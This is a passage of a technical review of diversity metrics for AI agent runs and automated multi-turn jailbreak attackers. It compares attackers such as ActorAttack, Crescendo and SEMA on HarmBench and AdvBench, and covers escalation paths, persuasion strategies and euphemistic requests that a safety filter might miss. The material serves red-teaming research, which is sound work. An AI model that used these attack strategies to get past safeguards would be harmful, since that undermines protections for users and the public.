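Each of the three tools gets a third of the calls, so the entropy of tool use is 1.58 / 2, or 0.79. After `get_contact`, the agent searches the calendar twice and sends the invitation once, which gives 0.92 / 2, or 0.46. The result is the same for `search_calendar`, and no call follows `send_invite`, so the transition entropy is 0.46.

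Both measures pool the calls of all runs, so longer runs count for more. *COGENT* (2026), a study of simulated computer users, notes this problem in its own pooled counts. Pooling can also hide repetition. An agent that takes a different path for each goal, but repeats that path every time it gets the goal, can still have a high transition entropy.

Whole-path entropy treats each complete sequence of steps as one item. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) calls it trajectory entropy. It equals $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log_2 p(\tau)$, where $p(\tau)$ is the share of runs that follow path $\tau$. If we compare only tool names in the example, runs A and B follow the same path and C follows another, so the entropy is 0.92 bits. If we also compare arguments, all three paths differ and the entropy is 1.58 bits.

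Arigbabu tried the measure on 72 synthetic runs, in which four kinds of agent each attempted six tasks three times. The agent that answered directly always took the same two steps and scored 0 bits. The agent that planned first scored 1.80 bits, and the one that could search and run code scored 1.89, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common paths. Because the traces were built to have these patterns, the test checks the arithmetic but not how useful the measure is on real agents.

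Whole-path entropy suits short runs because it treats two paths as equally different whether they differ in one step or in all of them. With trajectories of 26 to 70 steps, such as those of the coding agents discussed earlier, nearly every run will be unique, so the entropy will be close to $\log_2$ of the number of runs, however similar the runs are.

### Edit distance between runs

The third VISTA measure, TrajDist, counts partial differences. It represents a run as a sequence of pairs, each made of a tool name and the arguments written out as text. The edit distance between two runs, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer run keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the $P$ pairs of runs $s_a$ and $s_b$ that pursue the same goal,

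$$\text{TrajDist} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{a<b} \frac{\text{Lev}(s_a, s_b)}{\max(|s_a|, |s_b|)}$$

Turning A into B takes two substitutions because the day differs in two calls, so their distance is 2/3. Turning A into C also takes two edits, and turning B into C takes three, so the mean distance across the three pairs is 0.78. If we compare only tool names, A and B are identical and the mean drops to 0.44.

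Lu and colleagues tested the measures on a shopping agent and on a support agent for an education platform. They compared three kinds of simulated customer, with 100 conversations each. One kind looked things up through APIs, one used the website, and a hybrid did both. A language model then counted the distinct failures in the agents' replies. Each cell gives the results for the API, website and hybrid customers, in that order.

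| Agent | Model playing the customer | Transition entropy | Entropy of tool use | TrajDist | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-5.4 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.96 | 64 / 69 / 79 |
| Shopping | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 / 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.94 / 0.97 | 48 / 51 / 55 |
| Education | GPT-5.4 | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.62 / 0.68 | 30 / 24 / 34 |
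| Education | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.64 / 0.68 | 26 / 23 / 30 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that the coverage scores can stand in for a resource-intensive count of failures. TrajDist ranks the three customers within each row in the same order as the failures they found, but this doesn't hold between models. On the shopping agent, the hybrid customer played by Qwen has a slightly higher TrajDist than the one played by GPT-5.4 (0.97 against 0.96), but it found fewer failures (55 against 79). Transition entropy ranks those two correctly, though it barely separates the customers within a row. Many of the gaps are 0.01 or 0.02, and the table has no error bars.

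The shopping scores are also so high that they leave TrajDist little room to distinguish a varied set of runs from a very varied one. A mean of 0.93 or more implies that two conversations with the same goal share almost no calls. TrajDist requires arguments to match exactly, so a search for "red shoes" and one for "shoes in red" probably count as different calls.

One remedy is to score tool names and arguments separately. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) computes edit distance on tool names alone and separately measures how many argument values two runs share at the same step. It also reports the step at which two runs first diverge. Another remedy is to weight some edits less than others. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) clusters τ²-Bench trajectories using an edit distance in which the penalty for swapping two tools depends on their types. With plain edit distance, the runs nearest to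 a cluster's centre included unrelated sequences of calls, while the weighted version grouped runs with similar purposes.

Distance measures also differ in how they treat runs of unequal length. If one run is exactly the first half of another, TrajDist gives a distance of 0.5. *COGENT* compares only as many steps as the shorter run has, so its distance would be 0. *COGENT* warns that its distance is meaningful only alongside the runs' lengths and outcomes.

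An early difference can also cause later ones, because an agent that opens a different file sees different results from then on. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) therefore counts a disagreement at a step only for pairs of runs that agreed on every earlier step.

### Edit distance against embeddings

A direct comparison of edit distance and embeddings exists for reasoning traces, but not for tool calls. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, Wang et al., 2025) introduces LATR, a method for training a model on more varied solutions. LATR splits a solution into branches at words where the model is uncertain. It checks each new branch after 20, 30 and 50 tokens and deletes it if it is still too similar to the branch it came from.

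They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and tried four ways of measuring similarity:

- Edit distance on tokens.
- ROUGE-L, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, relative to the text's length.
- Suffix matching, the length of the longest ending of one text that occurs anywhere in the other, again relative to length.
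- Cosine similarity between embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

The researchers tuned the deletion threshold for each. The table gives the trained model's accuracy in per cent, along with results for deleting branches at random and deleting none.

| Rule for deleting branches | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix matching | 74.9 | 81.7 |
| Edit distance | 74.7 | 81.5 |
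| ROUGE-L | 73.9 | 80.5 |
| Embedding similarity | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| Random | 72.5 | 79.2 |
| None | 71.0 | 78.7 |

Embedding similarity did worst of the four, beating random deletion by only 0.4 and 0.6 points. Xing and colleagues think this is because encoders learn to tell topics apart and miss fine differences in logic. Countdown would expose this weakness, because multiplying 2 by 5 and multiplying 2 by 3 are different moves on the same topic. Several agent runs on one task also share a topic but can differ in their moves.

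The result is suggestive at most. The four measures are within two points of each other, and the paper's main text describes them as "very close". The paper gives no error margins, and the encoder was small and processed at most 50 tokens at a time. The experiment also evaluated each measure by the accuracy of the trained model, which depends on many things besides how well the measure detects variety.

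### Action Graph Similarity

Two runs that complete the same task must share some calls. If a task requires eight particular calls and the agent makes two more of its own choice, two runs with the required calls in the same order can be at most 0.4 apart on TrajDist. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed Action Graph Similarity to discount required calls. They wanted to detect distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, so their measure compares models rather than single runs.

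The method turns each trajectory into a graph whose nodes are tool calls, each with its name, arguments and result. Sequential edges link each call to the next. A dependency edge links two calls when the later one uses a value the earlier one returned, such as a reservation number. The method finds candidate dependency edges by matching text, and a language model then checks whether the value came from the earlier call or was already known, for example from the user. On 50 human-annotated edges, a model reached 96% accuracy.

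The score is the average of three parts.

**Optional tools.** A tool is mandatory for a task if every model that succeeded at the task used it, and optional if only some of them did. The score for two models is the share of optional tools that both used or both skipped. Suppose models A, B and C all cancel a flight successfully. All three call `get_user_details` and `cancel_reservation`, A and B also call `get_reservation_details`, and only B searches for other flights. A and B agree on one of the two optional tools and score 0.5, while B and C agree on neither and score 0. If mandatory tools counted too, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.5.

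Three rates capture a model's sequential habits in each trajectory: how often a call that changes data comes right before a call that reads data, how often it comes right after one, and how often the agent retries the same tool after an error. The score for two models is the cosine similarity between their rates, averaged over tasks.

The dependency part works the same way but with three other features: the share of calls that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of dependent calls, and the share of results that two or more later calls use.

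The dependency part looks too lenient. Chain length is a count, while the other two features lie between 0 and 1, so chain length dominates each feature vector. Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the vectors, so even large differences in chain length can barely lower the score. An agent with features (0.5, 2, 0.2) and one with (0.8, 6, 0.3) get a similarity of 0.99, although one chain is three times as long as the other. This may explain why 15 of the 18 models in the main experiment score between 87.5% and 94.7% on dependencies.

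### The evidence for the graph measure

Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on τ-Bench and τ²-Bench, using 50 tasks from each of three domains. Overall scores ranged from 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3-0324 to 84.3% for Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off. Kimi-K2 with thinking scored 82.7%, close to the 83.0% for Anthropic's own Opus 4.1.

Counting the mandatory tools instead of removing them raised tool agreement with Sonnet 4.5 by an average of 12.2 points for three models from other providers, while Opus 4.1 stayed at 87.5%. The gap between Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0.

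The paper also reports that pairs of models from the same provider score 5.9 points higher than pairs from different providers, but this figure is based on only three pairs. Opus 4.1 with Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.2%, two DeepSeek models scored 86.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 with Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.1%. Another table gives 82.1% for the Anthropic pair and 77.9% for the mixed pair, on what the paper describes as the same 50 tasks. The Anthropic pair still scores higher, but its score differs by 5.1 points between the two tables, which is nearly as large as the reported effect, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

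The distillation experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew in advance which model the student should resemble. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 trajectories by Sonnet 4.5, then measured its similarity to this teacher and to DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used in the training. For comparison, they used graph edit distance, which counts the changes to nodes and edges needed to turn one graph into another and doesn't distinguish mandatory tools from others. All the figures below are similarities.

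| Measure | To the teacher, before and after | To DeepSeek-R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Action Graph Similarity | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| Sequential habits | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Dependencies | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| Graph edit distance | 0.42 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 |

The student's Action Graph Similarity to the teacher rose and its similarity to DeepSeek-R1 fell, while its similarity measured by graph edit distance rose by about the same amount for both. The student had probably become better at the tasks in general, so its graphs looked more like those of any competent agent. The dependency score followed the same pattern as graph edit distance, and it accounted for about two thirds of the overall gain in Action Graph Similarity to the teacher. Optional tools and sequential habits accounted for most of the measure's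 ability to distinguish the teacher from DeepSeek-R1. The experiment had only one student and one teacher. Across the 16 models from other providers, the two graph measures gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.81.

A red team could turn the measure into a diversity score by comparing runs instead of models and subtracting the similarity from 1. Which tools count as mandatory would then depend on how many runs succeed. If only one attack succeeds, every tool it used counts as mandatory and no optional tools remain. Each further success can only shorten the mandatory list, so attackers with different success rates would be measured against different lists. Writing one fixed list by hand for each task would avoid this.

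### Shell commands, purpose and words

All these measures assume a fixed vocabulary of tools, but many coding agents do most of their work through a single shell tool. If calls are compared by tool name, a run that uses only the shell is one word repeated, so both entropies are 0, and a run of 20 calls and a run of 25 are 0.2 apart whatever the agent did. Including the full commands as arguments makes most runs look almost entirely different, because two runs rarely contain exactly the same command.

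Researchers therefore sort commands into categories first. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses five categories (exploration, modification, testing, navigation and utility), so printing a file in the shell and opening it in a file viewer both count as exploration. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) uses nine. One shell command can chain several actions, and *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) splits such chains into separate records before drawing the graph. The number of categories will affect the scores, as the size of the strategy dictionary did for conversations.

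A conversion scheme that is too coarse can erase differences altogether. Arigbabu ran a planning agent in two software frameworks, with a different model in each, and got identical entropies because the conversion reduced every run to the same five steps. Arigbabu states that this isn't evidence of identical behaviour.

The software around the model, often called a harness, also changes the trajectory. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 300 coding tasks in two harnesses, one with only a shell tool and one with separate tools for commands and files. It described each run by 16 structural features, such as depth and counts of step types. The two sets of runs were 3.81 apart, while random halves of one set were 1.48 and 1.74 apart. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small test on 14 tasks. GPT-5 and Sonnet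 4.5 agreed on 21% of optional tools in a minimal harness and on 76% in OpenHands, which instructs agents to be efficient. Diversity scores for agents are therefore comparable only within one harness.

Tool names also don't show why an agent made a call. An agent might call `search_calendar` for Ana on Monday to find a free slot or to learn when she will be away from home, and the call is the same in both cases. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes a similar limit in its own measure, the share of available tools that a set of tests uses, which counts one trivial call as much as many varied ones. Context shows part of the purpose. In the graphs of *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, looking up a file right after an error is a different node from looking it up at the start. The agent's stated reasoning might reveal more, but *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) leaves generic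 reasoning steps out of its graphs because they are hard to tell apart.

Two runs with the same tool calls may differ in what the agent tells the user, which matters when the harm lies in the message. Yang and colleagues measure this separately with Response Pattern Similarity. A language model sorts each agent's messages into five stages: authentication, asking for missing details, execution, confirmation and reporting. For each stage that both agents went through, a judge scores the similarity of their wording, structure, and link between reasoning and action on a scale of 1 to 5. Matching by stage avoids comparing unrelated turns, and it cut the variation between repeated ratings by 44% to 55%.

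Verbal and graph similarity had a correlation of 0.491 across the 16 models from other providers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture largely independent signals, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.79, so the measures could be unrelated or closely linked. In the distillation experiment, verbal similarity to the teacher rose by 1.36 points and verbal similarity to DeepSeek-R1 rose by 0.81, so the verbal measure was less selective than the graph measure. The ratings are also rough, because two judge models gave the same score in only 46% of 50 cases, though their scores were within one point of each other in 94%.

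## How topic dominates the scores and reorders the methods compared

Two attacks on the same goal share names, objects and technical terms, even when they approach it very differently. A diversity score can therefore rise just because the attacks cover more subjects. Song and colleagues measured this effect and found that it can change which attacker looks most diverse.

### Changing the strategy and changing the intent

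Song and colleagues crossed 50 intents from AdvBench with 14 strategies. Five strategies came from Déjà Vu, the dictionary of 397 strategies, and nine from PAP, a list of persuasion techniques. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a prompt for each combination. The researchers embedded the prompts with two encoders and calculated the average cosine similarity for three kinds of pair.

| Strategy list | Encoder | Same intent, same strategy | Same intent, different strategy | Different intent, same strategy |
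|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.068 to 0.129. Changing the intent lowered it by 0.283 to 0.370, which was 2.3 to 5.4 times as much, depending on the row.

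The first column also matters when comparing only attacks on the same intent. Two prompts that share both intent and strategy are 0.28 to 0.32 apart because the model words them differently each time. Prompts that share an intent but use different strategies are 0.35 to 0.45 apart, so 71% to 81% of that distance remains even when the strategy is the same.

The test has no pairs that differ in both intent and strategy, so it doesn't show whether a common strategy makes attacks with different intents more alike. One model wrote all the prompts, and it may have expressed some strategies weakly.

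Each item in the test was a single generated prompt, so applying the result to full conversations is an inference. The effect could be weaker in the opening messages of an escalating attack, where the attacker often hides the goal, and stronger in a full transcript, where the target's replies add a lot of text on the same subject.

### Erasing the intent with LEACE

Intent erasure removes the directions in the embeddings that reveal which intent a text pursues. Song and colleagues credit an earlier version to Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. In that paper, an attacker makes several attempts at one goal and earns a reward when a new attempt differs from the earlier ones. Each step is a new attempt, not a turn of a conversation. Because the attempts share a goal, their raw embeddings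 would be similar, so Beutel and colleagues removed the part that reflects the goal and compared the rest, which they treated as style.

Song and colleagues use LEACE, a method from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). It takes a set of embeddings, each labelled with its intent, and looks for whatever a linear predictor could use to guess the label. Such a predictor does no better than chance when every intent has the same average embedding. LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the embeddings as little as possible:

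$$\mathcal{E}(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the embeddings. The matrix $W$ rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. $P$ projects onto the directions in which the intents' averages differ. With $C$ intents there are at most $C-1$ such directions.

To see the effect in the detective-novel example, suppose a fourth user proposes the game from the second conversation, but about the novel set on a ship. In these invented embeddings, the first number is the same for all four users, the second reflects the novel and the third reflects the approach.

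| User | Novel | Approach | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Country house | Background questions | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Second | Country house | Game | (2, 2, −1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Third | Ship | Background questions | (2, −2, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Fourth | Ship | Game | (2, −2, −1) | (2, 0, −1) |

Before erasure, the first user is 0.22 from the second, who shares the same novel, and 0.89 from the third, who shares the same approach, so the score mainly reflects the novel. After erasure, the distances are 0.40 and 0, so the score reflects the approach.

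Real embeddings don't separate this neatly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear or finer-grained information about the intent may remain. For example, two attacks with the same intent label could be set in a hospital and a bank. Because the label is the same, LEACE isn't fitted to remove the setting, which a tester might call either topic or framing.

LEACE can also remove too much. Suppose we have only the first and fourth users, so the house always goes with questions and the ship always goes with the game. The two intents' averages then differ in both the second and the third number. LEACE erases this combined difference, so both users end up at (2, 0, 0) with a distance of 0, although they used different approaches. If an attacker chooses its strategy to suit the goal, LEACE could erase some of the real variety in its attacks.

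Small samples make the eraser more likely to remove framing along with topic. For the CoFiBreak training reward, the researchers first fitted the eraser on 104 intents with ten scripts each. They then updated the erased directions every 20 training steps, using at most two scripts per intent. An average of two scripts still contains much of each script's own framing, so erasing it probably removes some framing too.

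Computing the reward on LEACE-erased embeddings still seems to have increased diversity. In the ablation on 30 HarmBench intents, training without LEACE lowered turn-aligned diversity from 0.259 to 0.220, while first-attempt success rose from 66.7% to 70.7%. This evaluation used unerased embeddings, so it did not inherently favor the erased reward.

### Four versions of the turn-aligned score

Song and colleagues evaluated finished attackers by calculating TROJail's turn-aligned score in four ways, comparing attempts within one intent or across all intents, each with and without erasure. The table gives the results on HarmBench.

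| Attacker | Within intents | Across intents | Within, erased | Across, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.2582 | 0.4195 | 0.2772 | 0.3431 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.2530 | 0.4080 | 0.3577 | 0.3633 |
| X-Teaming | 0.2476 | 0.4094 | 0.2955 | 0.2885 |
| GOAT | 0.2424 | 0.4081 | 0.2899 | 0.2920 |
| TROJail | 0.2190 | 0.4248 | 0.3715 | 0.3655 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.2128 | 0.4421 | 0.2877 | 0.3203 |
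| Crescendo | 0.2012 | 0.4292 | 0.2903 | 0.3160 |
| ActorAttack | 0.1346 | 0.4046 | 0.1578 | 0.3015 |
| SEMA | 0.1218 | 0.3724 | 0.1714 | 0.1974 |
| ADV-LLM | 0.0787 | 0.3083 | 0.0982 | 0.0889 |

Within intents, X-Teaming scores higher than TROJail before erasure (0.2476 to 0.2190) and lower afterwards (0.2955 to 0.3715). Their order also reverses on AdvBench. AutoDAN-Turbo falls from first place to seventh. CoFiBreak is first or second in every column except the unerased comparison across intents, where it is seventh.

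That unerased comparison mostly measures how much the benchmark's intents differ from one another. If all ten attempts at each of the 159 intents reach a given turn, only 0.6% of the 1,263,255 pairs share an intent. Nine of the ten attackers score between 0.37 and 0.44. On AdvBench, CoFiBreak scores only 1.1 times as high as SEMA by this measure. The ratio is 2.6 within intents, 2.4 within intents after erasure, and 2.1 across intents after erasure, which is the paper's headline figure.

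The first two columns also give some support for extending the controlled test's result to conversations. For the seven multi-turn attackers, the average cosine between same-numbered messages is 0.31 to 0.54 lower when the conversations have different intents than when they share one. This drop is at least as large as the one from changing the intent in the controlled test. The comparison is rough, because the encoder is different and an attacker may also change its strategy with the goal.

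**Why holding the intent fixed isn't enough.** A shared topic makes all the distances within an intent smaller, but it shrinks some attackers' distances more than others'. Suppose the intent accounts for a share $a$ of each embedding's squared length, and the remaining parts of two messages have an average cosine of $c$. If the remaining parts are at right angles to the intent, the distance between the messages is

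$$d = (1-a)(1-c)$$

Two attackers with equally varied framing, for example $1-c = 0.8$, would score 0.40 if the intent accounts for half of each embedding and 0.24 if it accounts for 70%. Under this model, the HarmBench scores imply an intent share of about 41% for TROJail and 16% for X-Teaming. TROJail's attacker earns a reward for steering replies towards the goal, so it may keep its messages closer to the subject.

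The model doesn't fit AdvBench, where erasure lowered the within-intent scores of six attackers. One possible reason is the number of erased directions. The evaluation encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, returns 384 numbers per text. Erasing HarmBench's 159 intents can remove up to 158 directions, or 41% of the space, but AdvBench's 520 intents are enough to remove all 384. An exact fit to all 520 could therefore erase everything except the overall average, making every distance 0. Most of the AdvBench scores are well above 0, so the eraser must have removed less, but Song and colleagues don't report how many directions it removed.

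The last two columns help check whether any of the intent is left after erasure. If erasure gave all intents the same average for a given attacker, attempts at different intents would be about as far apart as attempts at the same intent. The two erased scores differ by less than 0.01 for X-Teaming, TROJail, GOAT and CoFiBreak, but they are 0.1578 and 0.3015 for ActorAttack.

After erasure, ActorAttack scores slightly above X-Teaming across intents, while X-Teaming scores almost twice as high within them. Leftover topic could explain this, probably because Song and colleagues fitted one eraser on all the attackers' messages together. This treats the attackers equally, but it can leave differences between intents that are specific to one attacker. ActorAttack builds each conversation around people and things connected to the goal, and their names may survive erasure.

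Song and colleagues use the erased comparison across intents for their main results. This comparison penalises an attacker that reuses one template for every goal, while a comparison within intents can't detect that reuse. The erased comparison within intents seems safer for judging how many ways an attacker can pursue one goal, because leftover topic affects it less.

### Why published rankings conflict

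*SEMA* ranks its own attacker below X-Teaming and above ActorAttack in diversity. Song and colleagues also find X-Teaming more diverse than SEMA, in all four versions of the score and on both benchmarks, so the order of those two seems reliable.

*SEMA* reports that its attacker scores 32% higher than ActorAttack, but in Song and colleagues' results, ActorAttack leads in three of the four versions on both benchmarks. SEMA leads only within intents after erasure, by 9% on HarmBench and 7% on AdvBench. Changing only how topic is treated can therefore reverse the order, but it doesn't reproduce the 32% lead.

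Halving the distances could explain this conflict only if *SEMA* computed its own score on a different scale from the ActorAttack figure it reuses. A difference in the text embedded for the two scores could also contribute to it. The three-turn cap on X-Teaming can't explain it.

Pooling 14 SEMA attackers could explain the higher score. Two scripts drawn at random from the pool come from the same attacker about 7% of the time. If scripts from one attacker are 0.122 apart, as in Song and colleagues' results, scripts from different attackers would need to be only about 0.195 apart for the pooled score to reach 0.19, half of SEMA's published figure. That seems plausible, because *SEMA* reports that training runs with the same base model and training target can settle on different tactics. A tester with only one attacker would see much less variety than the pooled score indicates.

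### Which conversations enter the comparison

Counting only successful attempts, rather than all attempts, can also change the order, because success rates differ so much between attackers. Song and colleagues include failed attempts. On HarmBench, 9.6% of ActorAttack's first attempts against Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, compared with 70.6% of SEMA's. ActorAttack's score is therefore based mostly on failures, while SEMA's is based mostly on successes.

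Comparing only successful attacks, as *PLAGUE* does, means scoring attackers on different sets of intents. With ten attempts per intent, ActorAttack succeeded at least once on 20.8% of the HarmBench intents and SEMA on 98.1%. A score for successes alone would therefore cover at most 33 intents for ActorAttack and 156 for SEMA.

The set of conversations compared also depends on how success is defined. On AdvBench, *SEMA* found that GPT-oss-20B answered ActorAttack without a recognised refusal in 88.3% of attempts, but a stricter judge counted only 6.5% of attempts as successful. A comparison that admits every unrefused conversation would therefore include nearly 14 times as many as one that uses the stricter judge. Verdicts can also change when the same judge is rerun. *SEMA* reran X-Teaming's own judge on X-Teaming's output, and 15.1% of the successes became failures.

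Many of the extra conversations may have drifted off topic. In one example from *SEMA*, the goal was a tutorial on identity theft, but ActorAttack's last message asked how the techniques of Frank Abagnale, a well-known impostor, had influenced modern security. Such a conversation keeps its original intent label, so comparing conversations within that intent doesn't hold the topic fixed. Drift could therefore raise an attacker's diversity score while making its attacks less useful.

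Researchers can reduce these problems by scoring the same intents for every attacker, drawing an equal number of attempts for each, and reporting all attempts and successful ones separately. A strict judge would narrow the successful set to attacks that stayed on their goal. The weakest attacker limits how many intents remain, so reporting that number with the score is useful.

### When topic belongs in the score

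A developer who wants to know whether testing has covered fraud, weapons and self-harm needs a score that reflects topic. Song and colleagues note that some attackers, such as Curiosity-driven Red Teaming, DiveR-CT and Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, choose what to attack as they search. Covering many subjects is part of what these attackers achieve, and a score that removes topic would hide it.

Attackers that receive their goals from a fixed benchmark all get the same intents. The benchmark therefore determines their topic coverage, and a high score across intents does little to distinguish them. The entropy over harm categories in *MultiBreak* is easier to interpret as a measure of coverage, because it shows which categories are missing.

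The other objection to erasure is that comparing attempts within one intent already holds the topic fixed. This is partly right, because differences between benchmark goals can't raise a score computed within one intent. The unerased within-intent score is also easy to reproduce, because it needs no fitted eraser. It works well for spotting near-duplicates and for comparing versions of one attacker that mention the goal about equally often. It is less reliable for comparing different attackers, as the reversal between X-Teaming and TROJail shows.

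Erasure can also remove useful information, because how openly a message states its goal can be part of the strategy. The Déjà Vu dictionary separates asking for illicit guidance directly from asking in euphemisms. The embedding of a direct request probably has a larger component along the intent's direction than the embedding of a euphemistic one. Erasing that direction removes some of the difference between them, although a safety filter might catch the direct request and miss the euphemistic one. How openly the goal is stated also matters in multi-turn attacks, where the goal often becomes explicit only near the end.

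Fitting the eraser on messages from attackers other than the one being scored would make it less likely to remove that attacker's habits along with the topic. Using many messages per intent and an encoder with far more output dimensions than there are intents would also help. Song and colleagues report their controlled test only for the original embeddings, and could repeat it on erased ones. If erasure works as intended, changing the strategy should lower the similarity more than changing the intent does.

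## Whether the scores register different escalation paths

Removing the topic from a score doesn't make it sensitive to order. Two conversations with the same moves in a different order follow different escalation paths, while adding small talk to the start of a conversation only delays its path. A score that registers paths should therefore place a conversation farther from its reordered version than from its delayed version. Averaging and turn-aligned distance both do the opposite.

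### Reversed paths and delayed paths

Suppose a user who wants the ending of the detective novel asks about the author (move *a*), the country house (*b*), and then the surviving guests (*c*). A second user asks the same three questions in reverse. A third opens with a greeting (*s*) and then asks the questions in the original order. To keep the arithmetic simple, each move has an embedding of length 1 at right angles to the others, so identical moves are 0 apart and different moves are 1 apart.

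| Measure | a-b-c against c-b-a | a-b-c against s-a-b-c |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between averaged vectors | 0 | 0.134 |
| Turn-aligned distance, not halved | 0.67 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 1 |

The reversed conversation has the same three vectors as the original, so their averages are identical. Adding the greeting changes the average slightly, giving it a cosine of 0.866 with the original average. In the turn-aligned comparison, the reversed pair matches only at the middle turn, so two of the three turns count as different. The greeting shifts every later message by one turn, so no turn matches and the fourth message has no counterpart. Under edit distance, undoing the reversal takes two substitutions, and removing the greeting takes one deletion.

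Only edit distance ranks the two pairs correctly. Averaging can't detect a change of order, so it scores the reversed pair as too similar. Turn-aligned distance detects the reversal but overstates the effect of a short delay, giving the delayed copy the same distance as three unrelated messages.

Real messages about one intent are much closer together than these invented ones. If any two different moves had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the turn-aligned distances would be 0.33 and 0.50, and the distances between averages would be 0 and 0.03. Both methods would still rank the pairs in the wrong order.

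Strategy labels ignore the order of moves, as averaging does. If each move has its own label, the reversed conversation has the same distribution of strategies as the original, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0. Adding the greeting gives a divergence of 0.14 if the greeting has its own label and 0 if the judge leaves it unlabelled. Counting distinct strategies, as Song and colleagues do, also ignores order.

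### Letting the turns shift

The obvious fix is to match messages by content instead of turn number while keeping their order. *TRACER* (2026), which trains simulated users to behave like real ones, compares simulated and real sequences of intents with dynamic time warping, a technique long used in speech recognition to match words spoken at different speeds. It does so because a simulated user may change intent in one turn where a real user takes two, and a strict turn-by-turn comparison would wrongly count this as a mismatch.

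Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DialFork*, applied dynamic time warping directly to turn embeddings. If $e_i$ is message $i$ of one conversation and $e'_j$ is message $j$ of the other, with all vectors of length 1, the cost of matching them is $c(i,j) = 1 - e_i \cdot e'_j$. A matching $W$ is a list of message pairs. It begins with the two first messages, ends with the two last ones, and at each step moves forward by one message in one conversation or in both. The method finds the matching with the lowest total cost, $W^*$, and averages the cost over its pairs:

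$$W^* = \arg\min_{W} \sum_{(i,j)\in W} c(i,j), \qquad d_{\text{DTW}} = \frac{1}{|W^*|}\sum_{(i,j)\in W^*} c(i,j)$$

A message can match several consecutive messages in the other conversation, but the matching cannot go backwards. In the example, the greeting and the question about the author both match the question about the author. The distances across the four matches add up to 1, so the delayed pair is 0.25 apart. The reversed pair stays at 0.67, and the ranking is now correct.

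Stretching adds nothing to the distance, so an attack that repeats one move five times before going on is at distance 0 from the same attack with the move made once. A tester might consider the two different.

Edit distance charges for each extra turn instead. Lavi, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021), in *We've had this conversation before*, adapted it to customer-service dialogues under the name convED. Tool calls are symbols that either match or don't, but two messages can be partly alike, so Lavi and colleagues made the cost of a substitution depend on the embeddings:

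$$D(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 \\ D(i-1,j-1) + \alpha\,(1-\cos(e_i,e'_j)) \end{cases}$$

In convED, inserting or deleting a message adds 1 to the distance. Replacing a customer's message with an agent's adds an infinite distance, so a message can only replace one from the same kind of speaker. With $\alpha = 1$, convED gives distances of 2 and 1 in the example, the same as ordinary edit distance.

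The scale $\alpha$ can determine whether the algorithm detects a shared path. Take two four-message attacks, s-a-b-c and a-b-c-d. Deleting *s* and inserting *d* gives a distance of 2 and aligns the three moves the attacks share. But messages in one Crescendo conversation are about 0.43 apart on average, so with $\alpha = 1$, replacing all four messages would give a distance of only about 1.7. The algorithm uses the smaller distance, so it would miss the shared path. Lavi and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for their data, and a red team would have to do the same.

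Speed isn't much of an obstacle to using convED. With stored embeddings, it took 5 to 6 milliseconds per pair on an ordinary processor, so comparing all 1,263,255 pairs in a set of ten attempts at each HarmBench intent would take about two hours.

### How alignment performs against known differences

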